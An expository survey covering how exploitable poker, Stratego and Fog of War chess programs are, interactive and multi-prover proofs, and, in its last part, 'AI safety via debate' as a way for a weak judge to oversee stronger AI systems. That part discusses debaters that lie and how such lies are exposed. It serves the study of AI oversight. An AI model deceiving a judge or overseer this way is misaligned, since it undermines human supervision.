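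The competition's results did not reveal such large weaknesses, since fewer than 24 mbb separated the top three programs in each of their matches. The competition ranked Slumbot above Act1, but local best response won more from Slumbot, up to about 4,020 mbb compared with 3,302 from Act1. These figures are lower bounds on how much each program can lose, so they do not prove that Act1 is harder to exploit.

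The search can also greatly underestimate a weakness. Against a player who always calls, a best response waits until all the cards are out and then bets everything if it is more likely than not to win. With 200 big blinds at stake, this earns 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, and earns 34. Forcing it to wait through the first two betting rounds raises its winnings to 49.

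Local best response failed more seriously against a program that distinguished every hand but whose strategy was computed for only a few bet sizes. When restricted to those sizes, local best response lost 536 mbb, although a full best response under the same restriction wins 90 mbb. With 56 betting options to consider in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403 mbb. Even the full best response had missed most of the program's exploitability, because it covered only the bet sizes used to compute the program's strategy.

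### What matches leave out

Playing against a near-equilibrium opponent is a poor way to detect some mistakes, such as bluffing at the wrong rate in the one-card betting game. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake: moves that lose value even against a perfect opponent, and good moves made with the wrong frequency. The benchmark uses a fixed, near-equilibrium opponent, so it detects only the first kind.

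That opponent, GTO Wizard AI, comes from a company that sells poker study tools. It beat Slumbot by 194 mbb per hand over 150,000 hands. When Provost and colleagues tested language models against it in March 2026, the best one, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb per hand, compared with 1,362 for GPT-4. The models randomised much less than GTO Wizard AI, so Provost and colleagues suspect that the models are highly exploitable, but the benchmark cannot measure how exploitable they are.

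Results against a varied field have a different weakness, since they depend on who else enters. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models play 900,000 hands of no-limit hold'em, 20,000 for each pair. Grok 4 came third overall, winning 271 mbb per hand, but it had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings. It ranked third because of large wins over particular opponents, and it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest entrant. It might have finished lower in a different field.

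Luck also affects match results, although researchers can reduce its effect. In limit hold'em, an ordinary match of 100,000 hands has a 95% confidence interval of 31 mbb, wider than the gap between Cepheus and most of its predecessors. The GTO Wizard benchmark uses a statistical correction that gives the same precision with a tenth as many hands. But no such correction can measure how a strategy would do against opponents it hasn't played.

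### Re-solving part of a game

A poker position has no single value, so a program cannot analyse it in isolation, the way a chess program analyses a chess position. The program can still work on one part of the game at a time if it has the right information about the rest.

Suppose player 2 in the one-card betting game faces a bet and has forgotten how often to call. The payoffs that Burch and colleagues store for the opponent are enough to recover the answer. They construct a modified game in which chance deals High or Low with equal probability, and player 1 then either accepts the stored payoff, $5/3$ with High and $-1$ with Low, or goes ahead with the bet. If player 2 now calls with probability $c$, player 1 can get

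$$\tfrac12 \max\!\left(\tfrac53,\; 1+c\right) + \tfrac12 \max(-1,\; 1-3c).$$

Betting is worth more to player 1 than the stored payoff with High if player 2 calls more than $2/3$ of the time, and with Low if player 2 calls less often than that. The total is smallest at $c = 2/3$, which is the forgotten strategy. The two cards keep their probabilities from the deal rather than those implied by player 1's bluffing, because player 1 could have chosen to bluff more or less often.

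*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that plays no-limit hold'em without ever storing a complete strategy. Before each move, the program solves the next part of the game from scratch, acts, and discards the solution. It keeps only two lists. One is its own range, the probability that it would hold each possible hand given how it has played. The other gives an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each hand.

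After its own move, the program updates its range by Bayes' rule. For example, if a player is equally likely to hold a High or a Low card, and bets with every High card and a third of Low cards, the player's range after betting is 3/4 High and 1/4 Low. The program also replaces the opponent's payoffs with those from its latest solution. Neither the range nor the payoffs change when the opponent moves, so the program never has to estimate the opponent's strategy.

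Solving to the end of the hand would still take too long. DeepStack therefore stops after a few actions and uses a neural network to estimate the value of every possible hand from both players' ranges, the pot and the shared cards. Looking ahead by at most four actions cuts the problem from $10^{160}$ decision points to at most $10^{17}$, and considering only a few bet sizes cuts it to about $10^7$, which DeepStack can solve in less than five seconds.

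Moravčík and colleagues prove a bound on the result. If the network's errors are below $\epsilon$ and each solution uses $T$ rounds of self-play, exploitability is less than

$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt T}$$

for constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ that depend on the game. Four times as many rounds halve the second term but do nothing about a poor network. The bound no longer holds once the program ignores some bet sizes, as it has to in practice. DeepStack beat professional players over 44,000 hands, but that is match evidence, and the theorem does not cover the version that played.

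### Fog of War chess and Stratego

Poker suits this method because the bets are public and each player hides only two cards, so there are about 1.6 million ways to deal private hands to two players. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. When a player considers what the opponent might believe about the player's position, boards that look unrelated can become linked. Following every such link can produce $10^{18}$ positions, too many to list during a game.

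*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes a program, Obscuro, that cuts these chains short. Obscuro stores every position consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and analyses a sample of at most a few hundred. It drops positions from its search tree once both players know that both can rule them out. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that this is not always sound, since a discarded position may still affect the best strategy.

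Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program and won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying skill. It then beat the top-ranked player 16–4 over two days. Obscuro randomises among at most three moves, and only when it calculates that this is safe. A version without these limits scored just under 30% against the standard version. An opponent playing a best response might still exploit the reduced randomness, but matches between the two versions cannot test that.

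Stratego hides far more information at the start. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of over $10^{33}$ possible ways. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that trains one network through self-play to choose moves and another to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, it samples likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out candidate moves and shifts its strategy a limited distance towards the moves that do well.

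Without the term that keeps the search close to the network's own strategy, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 of the network with no search. The search had found moves that worked against its own model of the opponent but failed against other opponents.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The organisers spread the games over three weeks, paid Niemeijer extra for good results and told him that the program would not adapt to him. He could therefore look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. This makes the series a better test of exploitability than a set of one-off games, although only one person searched for weaknesses, and only over 20 games.

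An earlier program, DeepNash, shows why these conditions matter. It won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that the strongest players had mostly left the site, and that those who remained did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

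In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report that their program for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information, beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also led all ten weekly rankings on the public ladder over two months.

### Bridge and partnerships

In bridge, four players in two partnerships are dealt 13 cards each, so there are about $5 \times 10^{28}$ deals. The players first bid for the right to choose trumps, and a bid also gives the bidder's partner information about the bidder's hand. Partners have no other legal way to share what they hold, and the opponents hear every bid. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, model each partnership as one forgetful player, so the hardness of team games applies.

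A bridge bid has no fixed meaning until both partners agree on one. Suppose a partnership earns 1 if both players follow an old convention, 2 if both follow a better one, and 0 if they follow different ones. Neither partner gains by switching alone, so a test that changes one player's strategy at a time would show no improvement over the old convention, even though the pair could double its payoff by switching together.

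After the bidding, one member of the winning side, the declarer, plays both of that side's hands, with the partner's cards face up on the table. The two defenders still cannot see each other's cards. Checking what the declarer's strategy guarantees therefore means finding the defenders' best response as a team, which is the hard case. Any pair of defender strategies that does well against the declarer's strategy still gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

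Team games without opponents are easier to evaluate. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and cooperate to score up to 25 points. Sokota and colleagues' two-player team averaged 24.654 over 10,000 games, with a standard error of 0.007. No team can average more than 25, so we can tell that this one is within about 0.35 points of the best possible average without computing the best strategy.

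Games with an opposing side have no such ceiling. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, Sokota and colleagues compared programs over 10,000 deals, swapping sides. Their program beat the previous best, PerfectDou, by 0.199 points per deal. The same program controlled both teammates, though each acted only on its own information, so the result does not show how well either would play with an unfamiliar partner.

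### Strong play and the hardness theorems

Two-player poker is not among the hardest cases, because both players have perfect recall. The game tree of limit hold'em was just small enough to solve with an enormous computation. When players can choose their bet sizes freely, the tree is far too large for any method that visits every decision point, as expected from the theory.

Stratego's online rules also limit the length of a game, so the theorems about play of unlimited length do not apply. A game is a draw after 200 moves without a battle, and every battle removes at least one of the 80 pieces, so no game can last much beyond 16,000 moves.

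Beating a world champion does not contradict a worst-case theorem, because Ataraxos plays on a board of one size and nobody has shown that its strategy is optimal. We also cannot tell from its wins how much of its success comes from being close to optimal and how much from the limits of human play.

The results show that strategies good enough to beat the best people can have short descriptions, even in games where most strategies have none. Ataraxos needs little more than a second per move on one processor. People may favour games with patterns they can learn, and a neural network can learn those patterns too. The worst cases behind the NEXP theorems need not have such patterns. In a small theoretical parallel, Gimbert and colleagues identify a restricted bridge bidding problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, although team games are hard in general.

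Computing the exact payoff that a strategy guarantees is PSPACE-hard in general when the strategy is given as a short program, and the game trees of Stratego and Fog of War chess are too large for the method that worked in limit hold'em. Researchers have built programs that beat the strongest human players in these games, but they cannot compute how much a best response would win against those programs.

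## What a weak judge can learn by questioning strong provers

A hardness proof translates a difficult question into a game. In the colouring game, for example, the team can always win exactly when the graph has a proper 3-colouring. Someone who could never analyse the game may still learn the answer by having strong players play it and seeing who wins. This takes only enough computing power to relay the moves and apply the rules.

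A judge who sees only a few plays of a game can easily be misled about which side has a winning strategy. For example, the statement $\forall y_1 \cdots \forall y_{40}\,(y_1 \lor \cdots \lor y_{40})$ is false, because the universal player wins by setting all 40 variables false. But a judge that plays the universal side by tossing coins will find that assignment only about once in a trillion games. Interactive proofs avoid this problem by changing the game so that random questions expose a false claim quickly.

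### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a judge (the complexity literature calls it a verifier) exchanges messages with a prover. The judge runs in polynomial time and can toss coins in private, while the prover has unlimited computing power. Both see an input $x$, and the prover claims that $x$ has some property, such as being a true quantified formula. After polynomially many messages, the judge accepts or rejects the claim. Chen, McCauley and Singh, in *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs*, give the two usual conditions:

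- completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can make the judge accept with probability at least 2/3;
- soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can make the judge accept with probability more than 1/3.

The judge doesn't have to trust the prover, because soundness holds against every strategy the prover could use. The judge may be wrong a third of the time in a single exchange, but if it repeats the exchange 250 times and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong verdict falls below one in a million.

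If the judge never tossed coins, the prover could predict every question and send the whole conversation as one written proof, so the judge could check only problems in NP.

IP, the class of problems that have interactive proofs, lies inside PSPACE. This follows because the judge's program is a short, fixed strategy, and the prover's best chance of acceptance is the payoff of a best response to it, which a computer can find in polynomial memory. *Lecture Notes 22* calculates this payoff on a tree of possible conversations, then checks whether it is at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

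Until late 1989, researchers had some reason to think that IP might be much smaller than that. *Lecture Notes 22* describes three results that then came within a month. On 27 November, Noam Nisan showed that several separated provers could convince a judge of the number of solutions to a formula. On 13 December, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan showed that a single prover was enough. On 26 December, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE. His proof appeared in a journal as *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992).

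### Replacing a formula by a polynomial

The method starts by turning the formula into arithmetic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace

$$\lnot a \to 1-a, \qquad a \land b \to ab, \qquad a \lor b \to 1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

The resulting polynomial has the same value as the formula whenever every variable is 0 or 1. It can also be evaluated at any other number, such as 2 or 40, where the formula is undefined, and the judge asks about its values at these other numbers.

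For example, the formula $x \lor y$ becomes $F(x,y) = x + y - xy$. Summing $F$ over the four settings of $x$ and $y$ gives 3, the number of settings that make the formula true. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 4. The judge checks this claim with the sum-check protocol, working modulo 101.

It first asks for the polynomial $g(x) = F(x,0) + F(x,1)$. The correct answer is $x + 1$, but this would expose the lie at once, since $g(0) + g(1)$ would be 3. The prover therefore has to send a different polynomial, say $2x + 1$, whose values at 0 and 1 do add up to 4. The judge then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and puts it in place of $x$. The prover's polynomial gives 81, so the prover is now committed to the claim that

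$$F(40,0) + F(40,1) = 81.$$

The true total is 41. To defend the new claim, the prover must send another false polynomial, this time in $y$, such as $41 - y$ instead of the correct $40 - 39y$. The judge picks another random number, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 34, but the judge computes $F(40,7)$ directly and gets 70, so it rejects.

The prover could have avoided detection only if the judge had happened to choose a point where the false polynomial agreed with the true one. The polynomials $x + 1$ and $2x + 1$ agree only at $x = 0$, and $41 - y$ and $40 - 39y$ agree only at $y = 93$. In general, two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable agree at no more than $d$ points. A prover who lies must therefore lie again at nearly every point the judge might choose, until the judge can check the last claim without help. In this example, any prover's chance of getting a false total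 accepted is at most 2/101.

Wu's *The sum-check protocol* gives a general bound of $nd/p$ on the judge's error probability, where $n$ is the number of variables, $d$ is the polynomial's degree and $p$ is the prime modulus used for the arithmetic. With 100 variables, degree 300 and a prime larger than $2^{100}$, the error probability is less than one in $10^{25}$. The judge reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates the formula's polynomial once, instead of trying $2^{100}$ assignments.

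Quantified formulas need two more steps. A universal quantifier becomes a multiplication, since the rest of the formula must be true for both values of the variable, and an existential quantifier becomes the arithmetic version of "or". But each of these operations can double the polynomial's degree, so after 100 quantifiers it might have too many coefficients for the prover to send.

The remedy uses the fact that $x^2 = x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1, so the protocol can replace $x^2y^3$ with $xy$. This keeps the polynomial's values where every variable is 0 or 1, which determine whether the statement is true, but changes it elsewhere. In the version in *Lecture Notes 22*, each quantifier is followed by one such reduction for every variable that is still free. For 100 variables, there are 100 quantifier steps and 5,050 reductions, and the judge checks each step with one more random number.

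The judge then knows whether the existential player can win the formula game, even though it has not seen a winning strategy, whose table could have $2^{50}$ entries. This requires the judge to evaluate the rules at numbers other than 0 and 1, which it cannot do if part of the rules is a black box.

### The colouring game with two provers

A strategy for the colouring game is a table of colours too long for the judge to read. Two provers can still convince the judge that a correct table exists if they cannot communicate during the questioning. Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced this kind of proof in 1988, and MIP is the class of problems that have such proofs. In 1991, *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, proved that MIP = NEXP.

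One direction is straightforward because a nondeterministic machine can, in exponential time, guess both provers' tables of answers and check them against every sequence of coin tosses the judge might make.

For the other direction, a judge that simply takes the opponent's place in the colouring game can miss an improper colouring almost every time. The judge picks vertices $u$ and $v$ at random, shows one to each prover and checks the two colours. If the graph has a proper colouring, honest provers always pass. But a graph with $2^{20}$ vertices has $2^{40}$ ordered pairs, about a trillion, and if the provers' colouring is correct except for a clash along one edge, only two of those pairs expose it.

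Babai and colleagues get around this by asking for more than the colours. Write each vertex as a string of $n$ bits, and let $A(b)$ be the number that stands for the colour of vertex $b$. There is exactly one polynomial that agrees with $A$ on all these strings and is linear in each variable separately:

$$\tilde A(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{b \in \{0,1\}^n} A(b) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{b_i}(x_i), \qquad \ell_1(t) = t, \quad \ell_0(t) = 1 - t.$$

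With two bits and the table $A(00) = 0$, $A(01) = 1$, $A(10) = 1$, $A(11) = 0$, the polynomial is $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$. Changing the last entry to 1 gives $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The tables differ in only one entry, but the polynomials differ by $x_1x_2$, which is nonzero whenever both variables are nonzero.

With 20 bits the effect is much larger. Suppose the judge picks each of the 20 coordinates from the whole numbers 0 to 999. If two tables differ in one entry out of 1,048,576, the difference between their polynomials is a constant times 20 factors, one for each coordinate. The difference is zero only if a factor is zero, and each factor is zero at just one of its coordinate's 1,000 values. The polynomials therefore differ at a fraction $0.999^{20}$ of the points, or about 98%.

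The judge has no correct colouring to compare with, so spreading out a changed entry is not enough. The judge must also check whether the provers' own table breaks a rule. Babai and colleagues do this for a formula with exponentially many three-variable clauses, and their method carries over to colouring.

The judge first tests whether the provers are using a polynomial that is linear in each variable. It picks random lines along which only one coordinate changes, asks for the polynomial's values at several points on each line, and checks that those values lie on a straight line. A table of answers that usually passes this test must agree with such a polynomial at nearly every point.

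Next, the judge assigns each pair $(u,v)$ a penalty, which is zero if the colours obey the rules and a positive whole number if they don't. The colouring is correct exactly when the penalties over all $2^{40}$ pairs add up to zero, because penalties are never negative and so cannot cancel. The judge can then use the sum-check protocol to test whether the total is zero. The sum also runs over some extra bits that record the working of the circuit describing the graph. At the end, the judge needs the value of $\tilde A$ at only two random points, and it gets these values from the provers.

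### Why the provers must be apart

All this assumes that the table stays fixed while the judge asks questions. A single prover could change it in response to earlier questions. Babai and colleagues attribute the apparent increase in power from PSPACE to NEXP to this difference between a fixed table and an adaptive prover.

The judge uses the second prover to check that the first answers from a fixed table. It puts all its questions about the table to the first prover, then picks one at random and asks the second prover that question too. The second prover hears only that question, so its answer cannot depend on the others, and its answers to the possible questions therefore form a fixed table.

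If the claim is false, a first prover that always follows that table will almost certainly be caught, so it has to depart from the table at least once. If a run contains 1,000 questions, the judge notices the disagreement with probability at least 1/1,000. The chance that the provers escape detection in all of 10,000 runs is at most about 1 in 22,000. The provers may talk between runs, because they face the same risk in each new one.

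NEXP is known to be larger than both NP and P, so this is a proved gain over written proofs that a judge can check in polynomial time, and over what the judge can decide alone without randomness. Nobody has yet proved either gain for a single prover, since P might equal PSPACE.

Honest provers may need a great deal of computing power to give consistent answers. For problems in EXP, they only need to be able to solve EXP problems, because the computation has only one correct record. A graph with a proper 3-colouring has at least six, because the colours can be swapped, and both provers must describe the same one. They can agree to use the first in alphabetical order, but finding it may take exponential time with a solver for NP problems. Babai and colleagues knew of no better upper bound on the computing power provers need for NEXP in general.

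Being unable to send messages is a weaker condition than being separate. Suppose the two provers had a device that gave the first a random colour, and gave the second the same colour if $u = v$ and one of the other two at random otherwise. Each prover would see only a uniformly random colour, which carries no information about the other's vertex. But their answers would pass the colouring test on every graph, even one with no proper colouring.

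Complexity theorists call such joint strategies no-signalling. Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, reports that when two provers may use any no-signalling strategy and each answers one question, the judge can verify only problems in PSPACE. With ordinary separated provers, the judge can verify every problem in NEXP by asking each prover one question.

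If the provers share entangled quantum particles, by contrast, the judge can verify exactly the problems in RE, the class of problems whose "yes" answers some program can confirm in finite time. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues proved this in *MIP\*=RE* (2020). *Nonlocal Games Through Communication Complexity and Quantum Cryptography* (2025) highlights that the judge can therefore confirm in polynomial time that a program halts, however long the program would run.

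### The classification of games with a judge

Provers can also oppose each other. In the systems that Feigenbaum and colleagues studied in 1995, a claimant argues that the answer is yes, an opponent argues that it is no, and a polynomial-time judge relays their moves and decides who won. The judge also chooses what each player sees. The table shows which problems these games can decide, depending on what the players see and remember. A player who forgets is equivalent to a team whose members cannot share what they know.

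| What the players see and remember | Exact version | Approximate version |
|---|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Both have perfect recall, but some information is hidden | EXP | EXP |
| The claimant forgets and the opponent does not | NEXP | NEXP |
| The opponent forgets and the claimant does not | coNEXP | coNEXP |

The class coNEXP contains the problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long evidence that a computer can check in exponential time. One such problem is deciding whether a succinctly described graph has no proper 3-colouring. Here the forgetful player is the opponent, who can refute the claim that no such colouring exists by answering questions about one.

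If both players forget, only bounds on the class are known. According to Gutoski, it contains every problem solvable in exponential time with a solver for NP problems, and it lies inside both NEXP$^{\mathrm{NP}}$ and the corresponding class for "no" answers.

In the exact version, the claimant can guarantee a winning probability of at least 1/2 if and only if the answer is yes. The approximate version requires that the claimant can guarantee at least 2/3 if the answer is yes, and that the opponent can hold the claimant to at most 1/3 if it is no.

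A judge who wants to learn the answer by watching needs the gap. Suppose the claimant wins with probability 1/2 in one case and $1/2 - 2^{-40}$ in the other. The judge would have to watch $2^{78}$ plays, about $3 \times 10^{23}$, just to bring the standard error of the average result down to the size of this difference. If the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, a few hundred plays are plenty. The approximate column therefore describes what a judge can learn from the games, while the exact column describes only how hard they are to evaluate.

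In games where both players see everything, Feigenbaum describes a way for the players to encode their moves so that the judge can pick the winner by reading only a constant number of randomly chosen bits of the transcript. If the claim is true, a claimant who plays well always wins, and if the claim is false, an opponent who plays well wins with probability at least 2/3. Such games can still decide every problem in PSPACE.

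The 1995 paper left open the complexity of the approximate problem with perfect recall. In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved that it is EXP when the game has polynomially many rounds and PSPACE when it has one, as Kol and Raz explain in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (2014). Feige and Kilian's construction for EXP replaces formulas with polynomials, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, according to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. The EXP upper bound comes from solving the game as a linear program.

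Computing a game's exact value is EXP-hard even if each player makes a single hidden choice, but a judge watching such a one-round game can decide only problems in PSPACE.

### Relying on a prover to be right

A judge who questions competing provers has to assume that the one who is right plays well. If that prover makes mistakes, a stronger prover on the wrong side may win. A judge with one prover or an allied pair doesn't need this assumption, because soundness protects the judge against false claims whatever the provers do.

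The assumption can be reasonable, and it reduces the communication needed. Kol and Raz imagine a customer who sends the same computation to two cloud companies, at least one of which is reliable. If the computation is a circuit with $d$ layers, an earlier protocol with one untrusted company exchanges a number of bits roughly proportional to $d$. With two competing companies and $r$ rounds, this becomes roughly $d^{1/r}$. For a million layers and three rounds, the number drops from 1,000,000 to 100, ignoring factors that depend on the logarithm of the circuit's size.

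Provers may be neither allies nor opponents, with each caring only about its own payment. Chen and colleagues let the judge pay each prover separately, so that one earns money for solving a problem and another for reporting the first one's mistakes. If a prover always loses at least one over some polynomial for a wrong answer, the judge can solve any problem that a polynomial-time computer could solve by consulting a NEXP solver repeatedly. Allied provers might give a false answer early to earn more from later questions, but individual payments can remove that incentive. Unlike soundness in an ordinary interactive proof, this result depends on the provers being rational.

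### Forgetting and secrecy

Hiding information between two opponents raises the class in the table from PSPACE to EXP. The class rises to NEXP only when a player forgets or a team's members are isolated.

The colouring game shows how a player's forgetting helps the judge. Suppose the judge asks one player for the colour of $u$ and then for the colour of $v$. A player who remembers the first question can pass on any graph, just as the team could when its second member saw both vertices. Keeping the questions secret from an opponent makes no difference, because the player being questioned still remembers them. If the player forgets $u$ before hearing $v$, the second answer can depend only on $v$, so the judge can test a table of colours that is too long for it to read.

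Randomising does not let a forgetful player avoid this, just as it did not help the team in the colouring game. Feigenbaum notes that a randomised strategy, which mixes complete plans, could take doubly exponential space to write down, which would be too long for a NEXP machine to guess. But if the opponent has perfect recall, the linear program for the game has only exponentially many constraints, and some optimal mixture uses no more plans than there are constraints. The machine can guess that mixture and check it in exponential time.

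With perfect recall, the problem is in EXP if the players may randomise, but Li and colleagues showed that finding the best pure strategy can be NEXP-complete. If the claimant is forgetful, the problem is NEXP-complete with or without randomisation. So unless EXP equals NEXP, forgetting makes these games harder even when the players may randomise.

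## Debate before a weak judge and the strategic questions it can settle

The simplest games with a judge are those in which both players see everything, and they let the judge decide only problems in PSPACE. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using such games to supervise AI systems. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question that a human judge could not answer alone, and the judge decides who won after following a single line of argument.

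### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater does best by maximising its chance of winning. The debates are a training method, and once trained, a system can give its answer without a debate.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Nobody lists all the considerations, such as beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to her first answer.

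Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong player's move is good, but can count the score after the game is played out from that move. Fully justifying the move would require considering every possible continuation. A single game is evidence about the other continuations only because each player was looking for the other's mistakes. Debate therefore depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

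"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. In each debate, one player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% in the debates. With four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the lying player had to name the false digit at the start. When it could change its answer as pixels were revealed, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The players could not misreport a pixel, and no people took part, so the experiment provides little evidence about arguments in words before a human judge.

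### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and give the debaters unlimited computing power. If both debaters play optimally and make polynomially many statements, the one who is right wins, and debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

The class of problems the judge can decide grows with the number of statements. A judge working alone can decide problems in P. If Alice makes one statement, she can supply a solution for the judge to check, so the judge can decide problems in NP. If Bob may reply once, the judge can decide problems in $\Sigma_2^{\mathrm P}$, the class discussed earlier for explicit games against a team. With a polynomial number of statements, the judge can decide problems in PSPACE.

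The proof uses the formula game again. Alice sets the existential variables, Bob sets the universal ones, and the judge evaluates the formula at the end.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem by counting primes, and a small example works just as well. There are six primes below 16. Suppose Alice says there are seven. Bob asks her to split her total into primes below 8 and primes from 8 to 15. She correctly says there are four below 8, so she has to claim three from 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob challenges that half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. Two more rounds bring them to a single number, say 15, which Alice must call prime. The judge checks that number and rejects her count. If her total had been correct, she could have given correct figures throughout, and Bob would have had nothing false to challenge.

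With numbers up to $2^{100}$, the same debate takes 100 rounds. The judge does some addition and tests one number for primality.

A single prover can also convince a judge of any statement in PSPACE, but the sum-check method would require human judges to evaluate their own judgement, treated as a polynomial, at numbers such as 40. A second debater avoids this, because the judge only has to assess statements that the debaters could make. The debate theorem therefore relativises, meaning that it still holds when everyone may consult the same black box, such as a person's answers to questions.

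In return, the judge has to rely on good play by the debater who is right, and optimal play may take enormous computing power. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for debaters with limited computing power, but it covers only problems that divide into parts in a way that tolerates some errors.

### Why both debaters see the whole transcript

In the prime-counting debate, Bob chooses each challenge after seeing Alice's latest figures. If he couldn't see them, he would have to guess in each round which half contained the false count. His chance of guessing right every time would be $1/16$ over four rounds and $2^{-100}$ over 100 rounds.

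*Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, 2026) calls a debate complete-information if each debater sees everything said so far before speaking. One such debate is enough, because the debater who is right has a pure strategy that always wins.

If the debaters hid moves from each other, the correct debater might have to randomise and so might win only some of the debates, as in the game with the hidden coin. The judge would then need to hold many debates and compare the results.

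Hiding messages does not necessarily let the judge decide more problems. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz study debates in which the side arguing "no" can hide some of its messages from the other side. If the players use pure strategies and the judge runs in polynomial time, these debates still decide exactly PSPACE. In the games that decide EXP, which Kol and Raz call refereed games, the judge exchanges private messages with each prover. The known construction again relies on polynomials that a human judge cannot evaluate.

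The judge may keep its coin tosses secret even in a complete-information debate. Gezer uses this to show that a judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses can decide any problem in P with arbitrarily small error. The debaters simulate a machine that reads the input with several heads. One debater reports what every head reads, and the judge secretly checks one head chosen at random. With four heads, 35 rounds are enough to reduce the error to 1%. The other debater may concede a round after a false report, so that a lie the judge missed can't keep the round going forever.

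The judge and both debaters can read the transcript, but each debater's reasoning stays hidden. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's earlier activations, the numbers a neural network computes before producing its output. They expect this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though a debater might still struggle to expose them to the judge. The theorem would not change, because debaters with unlimited computing power gain nothing from seeing each other's reasoning.

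### How little the judge has to read

A transcript of polynomial length may still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the input and transcript combined, to decide it correctly. The paper proves that the problems for which $O(\log n)$ bits are enough are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomially long advice string that may depend on the length of the input but not on its content.

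A simple example of the method is deciding whether a string of 1,024 bits contains an odd number of ones. A circuit can do this with 1,023 gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Alice writes down the output of every gate. If her final answer is wrong, at least one output does not match its inputs, and Bob identifies one such gate with a 10-bit number. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, for a total of 13 bits.

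For harder problems, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would have performed on the transcript, and Bob points to a mistake in it. If the judge's circuit has $m$ gates, the judge reads about $\log_2 m + 3$ bits.

The judge can't decide correctly by reading many fewer bits. A judge who reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each based on those already read, can look at no more than $2^\ell - 1$ different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, those positions must include every input bit. The judge must therefore read at least 11 bits in the 1,024-bit example and at least 20 for an input of a million bits. Letting the judge toss coins and err with probability at most one third lowers the bound only to $\log_2 n - 3$.

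In the debate method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of bits the judge must query depends on the size of the judge's circuit. For a million-bit input, a circuit with $n^2$ gates has $10^{12}$ gates, and the judge queries 43 bits, a tiny fraction of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that around 20 queries are enough for an input of this length, however complex the problem, but 20 is the lower bound.

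The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and that the judge is deterministic and described by a circuit everyone knows. Alice can't write out a person's judgement as a circuit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters can't see how the judge works.

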